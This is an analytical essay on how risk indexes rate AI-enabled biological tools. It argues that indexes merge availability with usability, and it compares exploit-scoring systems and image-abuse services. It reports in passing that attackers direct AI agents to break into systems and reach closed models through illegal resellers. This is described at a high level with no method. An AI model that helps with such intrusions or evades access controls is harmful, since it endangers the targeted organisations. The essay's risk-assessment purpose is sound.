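Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, webinar slides by one of the index's authors, divides the method into six stages:

1. Define categories of tool. There are eight, including protein engineering and laboratory automation.
2. Search for tools.
3. Draw up a shortlist.
4. Survey the field as a whole, including when and where developers released the tools.
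5. Assess each shortlisted tool.
6. Give each one a composite score.

A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196, and a targeted search added 45, which makes 1,131. The team then cut the list twice:

| Group | Tools | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| All tools found | 1,131 | |
| Tools that might have frontier capabilities | 367 | 32% |
| Tools the team scored | 57 | 16% |
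| Red tools | 13 | 23% |

BlueDot gives the starting total as 1,107, which is 24 fewer than the 1,131 on Zakaria's slide, and neither source explains the gap. Duplicates could be the cause, although the slide describes the 1,131 as unique tools. Or the team may have added tools after September 2025. The difference is about 2% and doesn't affect the later figures, since both sources give 57 as the number of finalists.

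The second cut matters more for interpreting the results. According to Zakaria, the team chose the 57 tools to cover a range of tasks, types of tool and misuse-relevant capabilities. Because the sample wasn't random, the 23% figure can't be extended to the other 310 tools. Applying it to all 367 would give about 84 Red tools, but the index shows only that there are at least 13, and the true number could be much lower or higher than 84.

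RAND's project page *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 15 Amber tools in addition to the 13 Red ones, which leaves 29 in the lowest category. RAND explains Red as high concern and Amber as a reason for case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria calls the three levels "recommended action", "consider action" and "no immediate action required". These names describe how urgently someone should look at a tool, not how likely someone is to misuse it.

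### A way to choose what to test

Zakaria presents the index as a way to pick tools for deeper assessment and recommends urgent, hands-on testing of the priority tools. Lee and colleagues used it this way in their RAND study of AI agents. They based their questions about choosing tools on those the index identified as state of the art, and picked tools for their practical tests from those it ranked high priority.

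Others have to do this sorting because developers rarely do it themselves. Only 2.5% of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey have a documented risk assessment.

Availability is a sensible factor in deciding what to test first. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release. This kind of index should also err on the side of caution, because rating a harmless tool too high wastes a few days of testing, while a dangerous tool that the index misses may never be tested. Lee and colleagues considered only tools in the index for their practical work.

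The same caution makes the ratings misleading when someone quotes them as estimates of risk. A tool that deserves a closer look because anyone can download it may prove too difficult for almost everyone who tries to use it.

### Whether the rating includes skill

The index combines a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its "maturity and availability". People who describe the index don't agree on what the second part is:

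| Source | What the rating considers besides the capability for misuse |
|---|---|
| Zakaria | Maturity and availability |
| Lee and colleagues, on how they chose tools to test | Maturity and availability |
| Lee and colleagues, in their introduction | Maturity and accessibility |
| Bengio and colleagues | Accessibility |
| BlueDot | Technological maturity |

None of them lists the skill a user needs as a separate factor. "Maturity" might include it, since a mature tool has often had time to acquire a good manual and a stable installer. But a tool can also be mature in the sense that laboratories have confirmed its predictions, and still be hard to install. Zakaria's slides don't define maturity, show the scales or give the rule for combining them, so it is unclear whether the maturity score reflects user skill. The safest reading is that a Red rating reflects what a tool can do, how developed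 it is and whether people can get it, and is not separate evidence about whether a novice could operate it.

An index could reasonably leave out the skill a tool requires. Zakaria warns in one slide that technical complexity is not the same as safety, because connecting a tool to a general-purpose AI, or building it into an agent that automates the work, could lower the barriers to misuse. An index that rated a tool lower because it was hard to use might have to raise the rating a few months later, when a better agent came out.

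This is a good reason not to treat difficulty as permanent protection, but a weaker reason not to measure it. An assessor can record that a tool was hard for a given kind of user, with a given agent, on a given date, and leave that entry out of the composite score. Readers would then know which barrier the rating excludes and could check whether it still exists.

Without a skill rating, the index is also hard to update. In the earlier example of a protein design model, a better agent can let more people get a correct result while the model and its terms of release stay the same. A rating based on the model's capability, maturity and availability has no obvious place to record that change.

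Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with their own tests because the public index does not name the tools it scored. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note this omission in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research event, and take it to be a deliberate precaution against misuse. They had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data, which left out some influential protein models. Lee and colleagues, however, could work from a private version of the index.

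### Eight open-source tools

The figure of 61.5% sounds precise, but it describes a very small group:

8 / 13 ≈ 0.615

Eight of the 13 Red tools are open source. Giving this as a percentage (61.5%) could make readers think hundreds of tools were surveyed, when reclassifying one tool would change the figure to 53.8% or 69.2%.

"Open source" is a loose term, but BlueDot calls these tools "fully open source", which suggests that the weights and data are public as well as the code.

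The figure also doesn't show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open. Availability is part of the rating, so if it pushes a tool's score up, open tools will be overrepresented among the Red ones. Suppose raters score 40 tools with equally worrying capabilities, 20 of them open and 20 restricted. Because availability counts, they put ten of the open tools in the Red category but only five of the restricted ones. The share of Red tools that are open is then

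10 / (10 + 5) ≈ 67%

even though half of all the tools are open and the open ones are no more capable. To find out whether openness and dangerous capability really go together, an assessor would have to compare them before combining the ratings.

### From open source to accessible

In January 2026 Zakaria wrote that over 60% of the tools in the top category are open source. Bengio and colleagues interpreted this finding the following month in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report attributes the high misuse potential of 23% of the "highest-performing tools" to "dangerous capabilities and accessibility", and describes 61.5% of these as "fully open source, making them accessible to potential malicious actors".

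The last phrase is true if "accessible" means available. But nothing in the public descriptions of the index shows that malicious actors could get correct results from these tools. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that they could, because the same chapter also uses "accessible" to mean easy to use.

In later RAND work, Lee and colleagues write that biological tools generally require specialised expertise, which is a barrier to misuse by non-experts. The index and the study share some authors, and Zakaria reviewed the study, so the same community of researchers regards these tools as both easy to download and hard to use.

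It would also be wrong to replace "accessible to malicious actors" with "safe because only experts can use them", since AI agents can now operate some of these tools, though inconsistently. A more careful version would be "Eight of the 13 tools of highest concern are open source, so people with little or no affiliation can probably obtain them, but it is unknown how many could use them, alone or with an AI agent."

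"Highest-performing" is a smaller change, but it also alters the meaning. The team picked the 57 tools partly for variety, so it may have left out some strong tools because similar ones were already on the list. Red tools make up 23% of that selection, but their share might be different if tools were ranked purely by performance.

### Rating skill separately

In February 2026 RAND published a second instrument, a risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design. ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, describes two axes, how severe the consequences of a biological modification could be and how much technical capability a person would need to make it, including how far AI helps people with less skill.

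Rating harm and required skill separately makes the score easier to update. When a better AI agent comes out, the skill needed to design a given modification may fall, but the harm it could do stays the same. An assessor can then change only the skill rating, and anyone comparing the old and new scores can see what changed.

The second axis is the closest that either RAND instrument comes to measuring usability, but it concerns the capability needed to make a biological modification, not to use a particular tool. If that capability includes laboratory skill, the axis is even broader. A tool could be very easy to use and still contribute to a modification that only a trained virologist could complete.

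Chan and colleagues take a third approach in their review of AI and biosecurity, sorting types of capability into risk tiers by how the capability for misuse, its accessibility and the potential consequences interact. Data analysis, for instance, falls in the low tier, while agents that carry out laboratory work fall in the high tier because the risk grows with their autonomy. Chan and colleagues stress that a capability's tier depends on context.

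The three approaches rate different things, and each leaves a different gap:

| Approach | What it rates | Whether people can obtain the tool | Whether they have the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Individual tools | Part of the rating | Not listed as a factor |
| RAND's risk-scoring tool | Biological modifications | Not one of the two axes | One of the two axes |
| Chan and colleagues | Types of capability | Under "accessibility" | Discussed as a separate risk factor, but not one of the three that set the tier |

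The skill ratings from the risk-scoring tool can't directly fill the gap in the index, because one modification may involve several tools, each of which may also contribute to other modifications. An assessor would first have to work out which tools each modification requires, and then test whether people can operate those tools.

### The planned Risk Index Observatory

Any one-off index goes out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the assessment. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, so it is developing the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), a platform that will keep tracking and rating new tools.

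RAND plans to eventually use automated web searches to find new tools. A specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and help with a first screening, and experts will review the tools that seem most important. RAND says it will assess each tool's "capabilities, accessibility and dual-use or misuse potential", but it doesn't explain on the project page whether "accessibility" will include the skill a user needs.

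When a language model screens tools by reading their technical descriptions, as in Epoch AI's survey, it can record only the availability that developers announce. The descriptions contain even less information about usability, because papers seldom report how many beginners failed to install the software.

Agents could make a rough usability test practical. Wang, Huang and colleagues' agents set up more than 50,000 scientific programs in a day, so testing each of the 57 tools on a harmless task would be a small job by comparison. Ten attempts per tool, or 570 runs in total, would be too few to estimate each success rate precisely, but enough to separate tools that an agent nearly always operates from tools that it nearly never does. The results would be weak evidence of how people do without an agent, so RIO would still need human testers for that.

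RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They will enter a model's characteristics and their deployment plans, and get a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says this won't serve as a safety certificate.

As described earlier, moving a tool from open weights to a supervised API lowers its availability but raises its usability. If the calculator has a single accessibility setting, someone has to decide in advance whether this change raises or lowers it. Separate settings for availability and usability would let the developer see both effects.

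RIO's public website will have high-level summaries, but only trusted government audiences will see more detailed assessments. Secrecy about particular tools is reasonable, but most readers will again see only totals and colours. RAND could report availability and usability as separate totals without naming any tool. An invented example is "eight of 13 Red tools are downloadable, and a current agent completed a harmless task with five of those eight". This is much harder to misread than a percentage of "accessible" tools.

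The distinction will matter more if governments attach consequences to the ratings. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report from December, Lee (2026) proposes an "if-then" framework that links hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds and policy responses. The right response depends on which barrier remains. If a developer hasn't released a tool, a government could press for vetted access. Restricting downloads of the eight open-source Red tools wouldn't remove the copies people already have, so it would make more sense to focus on which agents will run the tools for strangers and on later steps such as ordering DNA.

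## Exploit code and image-manipulation software: availability compared with actual use

Misuse is common in computer security and synthetic sexual images, so these fields offer many cases for testing whether availability alone determines misuse, while biology offers too few. If availability alone did determine misuse, people would most often misuse the tools that anyone can download.

### What security scores record

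A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is code that does so. Researchers often publish a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real but may need much more work before it is reliable.

Companies can't fix every flaw at once. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research on hundreds of companies that found a median monthly repair rate of 15.5% of open vulnerabilities. To decide what to fix first, companies use scoring systems, of which three are widely known:

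- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw itself, not the probability that someone will exploit it, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out.
- **EPSS** (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days.
- **SSVC** (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) leads to a decision instead of a number, based on questions about the flaw and the organisation, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026).

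All three separate facts that a single "exploit available" box would merge:

| Fact | CVSS 4.0 | EPSS | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has published a proof of concept | "PoC" under exploit maturity | Inputs for code on two public sites | "Proof of concept" under exploitation |
| Someone has packaged a working exploit | No separate value | A separate input for one large collection | No separate value |
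| An attacker could automate the attack | Recorded, but doesn't change the score | No direct input | A separate yes-or-no question |
| Attacks have occurred | "Attacked" under exploit maturity | What the system predicts | "Active" under exploitation |

CVSS gives a flaw a lower score when someone confirms that it has no public exploit and no known attacks, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. If nobody enters this information, CVSS uses the worst case, according to the copy of the specification on CISO2CISO, so a flaw that nobody has checked gets the same score as an otherwise identical flaw under attack. A risk index that leaves out user skill similarly gives a tool that only specialists can run the same rating as one that anyone can run.

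None of the three systems tests how usable an exploit is. According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS counts the existence of exploit code as evidence but never checks whether the code works, apart from what data partners report.

The systems also disagree about which vulnerabilities matter most. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), Koscinski and colleagues compared these three and a fourth on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that only five of them appeared in every system's top 100. Since the systems measure different things, this is more a reason not to use one in place of another than a sign that one of them is broken.

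### Free exploits and exploits for sale

Allodi and Massacci ran the classic test of whether public exploit code predicts attacks, using a case-control study. In this kind of study, which helped link smoking with lung cancer, researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people who don't, and look for differences in their past. Allodi and Massacci's cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers use.

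For the preprint, Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, drew on three other lists. One was the US government's database of 49,599 known vulnerabilities. Another was a free public database with exploit code for 8,122 of them. The third covered 114 vulnerabilities in exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals sell to each other. From each list they repeatedly drew random samples in which the potential damage was similar to that of the attacked vulnerabilities:

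| List | Attacked, if CVSS rated it medium or high | Attacked, if CVSS rated it low |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits for sale | 82% (76 of 93) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| Free exploit database | 12% (104 of 878) | 1.3% (3 of 235) |
| All known vulnerabilities | 5% (48 of 960) | 1.4% (4 of 289) |

Attackers had used most of the vulnerabilities in the kits, but only about one in eight of the more severe vulnerabilities with free public code. The public database covered only 393 of the 1,277 attacked vulnerabilities (31%).

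The 2014 journal version found a much larger effect for public code, though exploits for sale were still the better predictor. The estimated effect of public code therefore depends heavily on the details of the analysis.

Attackers made more use of the exploits that were harder to obtain. Anyone could download the public code for free, while an exploit kit cost money and the buyer had to find a seller. But the kit took much less skill to use.

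Ease of use probably doesn't fully explain this. Kit sellers have good reason to pick flaws in popular software that will make their customers money, and attackers might have used those flaws anyway. Symantec's data also mostly captured mass attacks, which are what kits are for, and would have missed many attacks aimed at a single organisation. The data on kits and the data on attacks therefore partly cover the same events.

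### Newer predictions

Those figures are more than a decade old, and exploit kits were specific to that period. Jacobs and colleagues had far more data for the third version of EPSS. Of 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of 2022, 24,133 had public exploit code, and sensors around the world had recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 since July 2016. Even if all 12,243 had public code, about half of the vulnerabilities with public code would have no recorded exploitation attempts.

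The team then tested several rules for choosing what to fix against the attacks recorded in December 2022. One rule was to fix everything in Metasploit, a free collection of packaged exploits that security testers use:

| Rule | Share of chosen flaws that attackers tried to exploit | Share of all such flaws that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| In Metasploit | 60.5% | 14.9% |
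| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 78.5% | 67.8% |

We can work out a limit for public code in general from the same data. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 vulnerabilities that month, so the share of those with public code that saw an attempt was at most

8,000 / 24,133 ≈ 33%

compared with 60.5% for those in Metasploit. This is a better comparison than the one with exploit kits, because Metasploit and the other public code are both free. What differs is how much work remains for the user. The choice of flaws is still a problem, since people may be more likely to package exploits for flaws that attackers already favour.

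Packaging isn't necessary for misuse either, since 85% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit that month were not in Metasploit. An assessor who looked only at easy public tools would have missed most of the activity.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) counts an attempt whether or not it succeeds, even if the target doesn't have the flaw. It also can't distinguish criminals from researchers scanning the internet. It measures how many flaws people try to use, which is closer to actual use than a download count but is a poor guide to how often they succeed.

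The fourth version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) came out in March 2025. According to *Introducing EPSS v4*, a post by its developer, Empirical Security, a rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would cover 50.7% of about 239,000 vulnerabilities. It would catch 74.6% of those that attackers tried to exploit in the following month, while picking the same number at random would catch about half. EPSS caught roughly as many as the CVSS rule by choosing only 6% of all vulnerabilities.

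Even so, 53% of the flaws flagged by EPSS had no recorded exploitation attempt that month. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (NIST, 2025) also warns that EPSS has "known inaccurate values". Public exploit code helps predict attacks, but the best predictions combine it with well over a thousand other facts, such as who made the software and how old the flaw is.

### Attackers with agents

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attackers who use AI agents. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combine automation software originally built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers.

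The attacks were familiar and exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of those it saw. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the AI agents were faster and more thorough than people working without these tools, and cheap to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect.

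Johnson describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker named a target and left the method to an agent, which found a way in after 90 minutes. This is good evidence that an attacker can now hand an agent work that used to take skill.

It is much weaker evidence that novices are behind the rise. A short instruction can come from a beginner who knows nothing else to write or from an expert who wants to save time. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, so at least some of the users were probably skilled. The published accounts don't break the attacks down by attackers' experience. To show that attacks now require less skill in practice, the NCSC would need to find successful attackers who could not have done the same thing a year earlier.

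The timing suggests that the availability of models alone doesn't explain the increase. A CrowdStrike analyst told a conference that attackers were using "older models", whose weights were presumably public before September. The software that turns a model into an agent may have been the new element. But people also have to obtain that software, and the resellers made closed models available to people who couldn't get them legitimately. Availability and usability both seem to have increased, and we can't separate their effects using the attack reports.

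Capability and use can also grow at different speeds. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November, AI was helping companies find unusually large numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" on December 1 after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. That result shows what models can do in a test, so it is not evidence that attackers are already doing it.

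### Downloads and hosted services for sexual images

Software for making fake sexual images of real people without their consent has more clearly become easier to use. The early programs were free to download, but users needed a suitable graphics card and had to train a model themselves. Many people now use hosted services, which typically run on a web page or in a messaging app. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes these services as having a low barrier to entry.

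Downloadable image-manipulation tools are still available. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a count of almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models for depicting real people, most of them for sexual images. It also cites the publication Indicator's audit of 85 hosted sites.

These numbers can't show which route matters more. There are about 400 downloadable variants for every site in the audit, but one site can serve a very large number of people, while a variant may have only a few users. A fair comparison would follow both routes over the same months and count how many people ended up with an image. Counting site visits and downloads would be a start, but it would overstate use, because many visitors leave without making an image and some people who download a model never get it to run.

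Earlier abuse centred on celebrities, but in a large study of one online forum, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), 55.78% of the people depicted were not celebrities, and the figure for videos was 60.26%. This change is consistent with a lower barrier to use, because an easy tool that needs few pictures would make ordinary people easier to target. However, one forum's users may not be typical.

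That forum also shows that counting the people who can operate a tool leaves out others who can get results from it. Members post requests and other members fulfil them, so the person who asks for an image needs neither the software nor the skill to run it. An AI agent does something similar for a novice in biology.

Several other explanations could account for the growth of hosted services:

- **Better images.** Newer models produce more convincing results, which would attract more users. But people can download improved models as well as reach them through a website, so quality explains growth in the total better than it explains a move from downloads to hosted sites.
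- **Advertising.** *It Takes a Forum* identifies forum members who promote these services. Advertising makes more people aware that a tool exists, which is the first of the seven steps of use, and it could increase visits even if the service were no easier to operate than before.
- **Price.** Hosted services often charge, while many models are free. For someone who already owns a good graphics card, price therefore favours the download. For someone who doesn't, a small fee is much cheaper than buying one.

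An assessor could separate price from ease of use by looking only at people who already own suitable hardware. If most of them still pay for a hosted service, convenience is probably the reason. The effect of advertising is harder to separate from ease of use, because the businesses that make a tool easy to use also promote it.

Closing a hosted service would be another test. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that Google's sign-on worked on 53. If those companies withdrew their services, the downloadable models would still be as available and as good as before, so a lasting fall in the number of new images would show how much of the abuse depended on hosting. However, the sites' advertising would probably stop at the same time, which could explain part of the fall.

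The evidence on images so far is consistent with ease of use driving misuse, but it is weaker than the evidence on exploits, because the security studies can at least compare different kinds of tools with attacks in the same month.

### Why biology may be different

In both fields, the software's output is the harm or comes immediately before it. In biology, laboratory work comes between the output and the harm, so if more people can use the software, the effect on the number who can cause harm may be much smaller.

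Suppose 1,000 people have a protein design tool, and a new agent raises the share who can get a correct result from 5% to 50%. The number of successful users rises tenfold, from 50 to 500. If the original 50 are mostly biologists, perhaps 10% of them could also do the laboratory work. The 450 newcomers have less training, so suppose that only 2% of them could:

before: 50 × 0.10 = 5

after: 5 + 450 × 0.02 = 5 + 9 = 14

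The number of people who could finish both stages rises less than threefold. If the newcomers were as capable in the laboratory as the original users, it would rise tenfold, from 5 to 50. An assessor therefore needs to know who the new users are as well as how many there are.

Attackers and people who manipulate images also find out almost immediately whether an attempt worked, and they can try again cheaply, whereas recognising a successful protein design may take a laboratory test.

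Motivation differs too. Computer crime and hosted image services both make money, so they attract people who improve the tools and sell them to others. Far fewer people are likely to want a biological weapon, and a market that packages biological tools for criminals might never develop. Even without one, general-purpose AI agents could make those tools easier for criminals to use, because developers keep improving the agents for legitimate customers.

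Security researchers can correct EPSS every day against millions of recorded attempts. Biology has no comparable record, so nobody can check whether a tool's availability, its usability or some combination of the two predicts misuse. The low rate of use among published exploits is also less reassuring for biology, because the harm from a missed case could be much greater. A company can tolerate a scoring system that misses some attacks, but a single successful misuse of a biological tool could do more harm than thousands of ordinary computer break-ins.

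## How a combined score misclassifies tools

A badly built score for biological AI tools could go uncorrected for years without a record of misuse to check it against. But we can use simple arithmetic to find in advance where a score that combines availability and usability will fail.

Suppose an assessor rates three invented tools from 1 to 5 on availability and usability, then averages the two ratings to get an accessibility score:

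- **Tool A** is a protein design model with open weights. Anyone can download it, but running it takes a specialist.
- **Tool B** does the same job through a simple web form, but only researchers whom the developer has approved can log in.
- **Tool C** is a download that requires a short application and some familiarity with the command line.

| Tool | Availability | Usability | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
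|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.24 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.24 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The geometric mean of two ratings is the square root of their product, so Tool A gets √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.24. The minimum is the lower of the two ratings. (This is not a model of the Global Risk Index, which lists different factors and whose formula isn't public.)

### Compensation

The three tools get the same average because a high rating on one part of a composite score offsets a low rating on another, which is called compensation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their living conditions would be very different. Their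 geometric means do differ, at 2.14 and 6.

Changing the type of mean reduces compensation but doesn't remove it. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make this point about power means, a family that includes the average and the geometric mean. With the geometric mean, Tool B's excellent usability still lifts its score from 1 to 2.24.

Using the lower of the two ratings as the combined score prevents a high rating on one part from offsetting a low rating on the other, but it discards the higher rating. A tool rated 1 on both parts would get the same score as Tool A, even though far more people can obtain Tool A.

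Adjusting the weights doesn't help either, because no weighting puts Tool C first outright. If availability counts for 60% of the score, Tool A gets 3.4, Tool C gets 3 and Tool B gets 2.6. If it counts for 40%, A and B swap places.

Weights can also change real rankings considerably. The OECD handbook recalculates a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement with several sets of weights. South Korea comes fifth of 23 countries with equal weights and second with weights derived from experts' comparisons of the indicators.

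### From ratings to people

To see which score is closest to the truth, we need to know how many people could get a result from each tool. Suppose 10,000 people try:

| Tool | Share who can obtain it | Share of those who get a correct result | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.8 | 160 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 900 |

Tool C has ten times as many successful users as Tool A, but the same average. The geometric mean and the minimum both correctly rank Tool C first, but neither separates A from B, and both make the gap between C and the others look much smaller than it is.

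The average fails because it treats availability and usability as separate contributions, when the effect of each depends on the other. If usability rises by ten percentage points, Tool A gains 900 successful users and Tool B gains only 20, because so few people can log in to Tool B. The OECD handbook warns that adding up indicators assumes there are no synergies or conflicts between them. It gives the example of air pollutants that damage plants more together than the sum of their separate effects.

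There is one case in which an average works. Suppose each step on both scales multiplies the probability by the same amount, so that 1 means 1%, 3 means 10% and 5 means 100%. The three tools then have these chances of success:

Tool A: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

Tool B: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Tool C: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Each tool would have 100 successful users, so the tie would be correct and the geometric mean's ranking of Tool C first would be wrong. Adding ratings on such a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

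The scales in the main example have uneven steps. Going from 1 to 3 on usability multiplies the success rate by 30, while going from 3 to 5 multiplies it by less than 3. Raters who choose between words such as "difficult" and "easy" have no reason to space the steps evenly. An assessor therefore can't choose the right formula without knowing what the ratings mean in practice.

### Three kinds of error

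Suppose the assessor wants to prioritize tools that at least 500 of the 10,000 people could use successfully. Only Tool C qualifies, but a cut-off of 3 on the average score selects all three tools, and a higher cut-off selects none.

**A false alarm** is a tool that gets a high priority even though few people can use it. Tool A is a false alarm if the assessor selects every tool with an average of 3. Its open weights make it look worrying, but only 90 people succeed.

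**A miss** is a tool that gets a low priority although many people can use it. Suppose that Tool B's developer keeps the code private but opens the web form to the public. Now 60% of the 10,000 can reach it, and half of those succeed, fewer than before because the new users are less skilled:

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3,000

Suppose a tool has 3,000 successful users but its code is not public. An assessor who judges availability by whether the code is public would still rate the tool's availability 1. Its average score would then be 3 at most, so a cut-off of 3.5 would miss it. Rating each route to a tool separately prevents this mistake.

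**An out-of-date score** was right once. If a new AI agent raises Tool A's usability from 0.01 to 0.4, the number of successful users becomes

10,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 3,600

Tool A goes from last place to first, although the tool hasn't changed. If the index publishes only a colour, readers can't tell which part needs rechecking.

### Colours and risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that turns two ratings, usually how often something happens and how severe it is, into a colour or priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to very different risks.

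Coarse categories limit the Global Risk Index too. Its 57 scored tools form 1,596 possible pairs. In 589 of these pairs (37%), both tools have the same colour, so the colours can't show which tool deserves attention first.

Cox found a more serious problem when the two ratings tend to move in opposite directions. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. The same reasoning applies to availability and usability. Suppose that the two probabilities always add up to 0.75, and that raters call anything above 0.5 high. They label a tool "medium" if one part is high and "low" if neither is:

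| Availability | Usability | Label | Successes among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 900 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 1,400 |

Every "medium" tool has fewer than 1,250 successful users and every "low" tool has at least 1,250, so the matrix ranks every pair of "medium" and "low" tools in the wrong order.

The contrast between RFdiffusion3 and GPT-Rosalind suggests that real tools might show a milder version of this pattern. Nobody appears to have measured how strong the relationship is, and it has many exceptions, such as free public web servers.

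The problem may also be smaller in practice than in theory. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The lowest colour covered a thousandfold range of risk, but every infection with a higher colour had a higher calculated risk. Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

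This is modest reassurance, because the researchers used one small dataset and judged severity themselves. They also used logarithmic scales, which may have helped for the reason given above. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

### What a correlation of zero can hide

Merging the two ratings can also mislead researchers who study many tools at once. According to Chan and colleagues, the Global Risk Index found no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility. A reader might conclude that the most capable tools are about as easy to obtain, and about as easy to use, as the rest. Neither conclusion is safe if "accessibility" merges the two, because opposite trends can cancel out. Five invented tools show how:

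| Capability | Availability | Usability | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

In this example, capability has a correlation of 0.85 with availability and −0.97 with usability, but exactly 0 with their average. The most dangerous tools are the easiest to get and the hardest to use. This pattern would matter because a better agent would remove the main barrier to using those tools.

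Conversely, developers might restrict their most capable tools but give them convenient interfaces, in which case the approval process would be the main protection. A zero correlation between capability and the combined rating is consistent with both situations, and also with the simpler one in which neither part of the rating is related to capability.

Such trends may lie behind the index's result, but nothing shows that they do. If the index's "accessibility" covers only how openly developers released their tools, there is no usability rating to cancel anything out, and the result doesn't bear on usability. The sample is also small, with only 57 tools, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.26 in either direction. Publishing the correlation for each part separately would show whether such trends lie behind the result, without naming any tool.

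### Checking a score against results

The OECD handbook recommends comparing a composite score with something measurable that it ought to predict. In its example, a technology index accounts for 47% of the variation in income per person among OECD countries. Norway is an exception because its oil makes it richer than its technology score suggests.

For an accessibility score, the natural comparison is the number of people who get a correct result. An assessor could run the check in four steps:

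1. Score the tools and record the scores before any testing.
2. Pick tools from every part of the scale, including some with low scores.
3. Give groups of people a harmless task and the name of a tool, and count how many obtain the tool and finish the task.
4. Work out how often, for a pair of tools, the one with the higher score also had more successful users.

In the third step, participants must obtain the tool themselves. If the assessor instead hands it to them and multiplies their success rate by a separate availability figure, the result may be wrong, because people who manage to get a tool may also be better at using it. Suppose 30% of people can obtain Tool C, and 30% of a random group can use it when given it, so the predicted success rate is 9%. If 45% of those who obtain it unaided can use it, the true rate is 13.5%.

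The handbook also warns against double counting. Many indexes of sustainable development include national income, so researchers should remove it before checking whether the index predicts income. Similarly, an assessor who used a trial to set the usability ratings needs a different trial to check the score.

Such a check would be expensive with human participants. Testing 30 tools with 20 people each takes 600 sessions, and 20 people are too few to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 5%. AI agents could do a first round cheaply, but the results would show only how well the score predicts what agents can do. Neither trial would show whether the score predicts misuse, which also depends on people's intentions and laboratory work.

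Neither Zakaria's slides on the Global Risk Index nor RAND's description of the planned Risk Index Observatory mentions a check against trial results. RAND says the observatory's calculator will give developers a "calibrated" estimate of risk, but not what it will calibrate the estimate against. RAND's tests of AI agents can't show whether the index's ranking works, because the researchers chose tools that the index had ranked as high priority. They would also need to test tools from the bottom of the ranking.

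### Irreversible release

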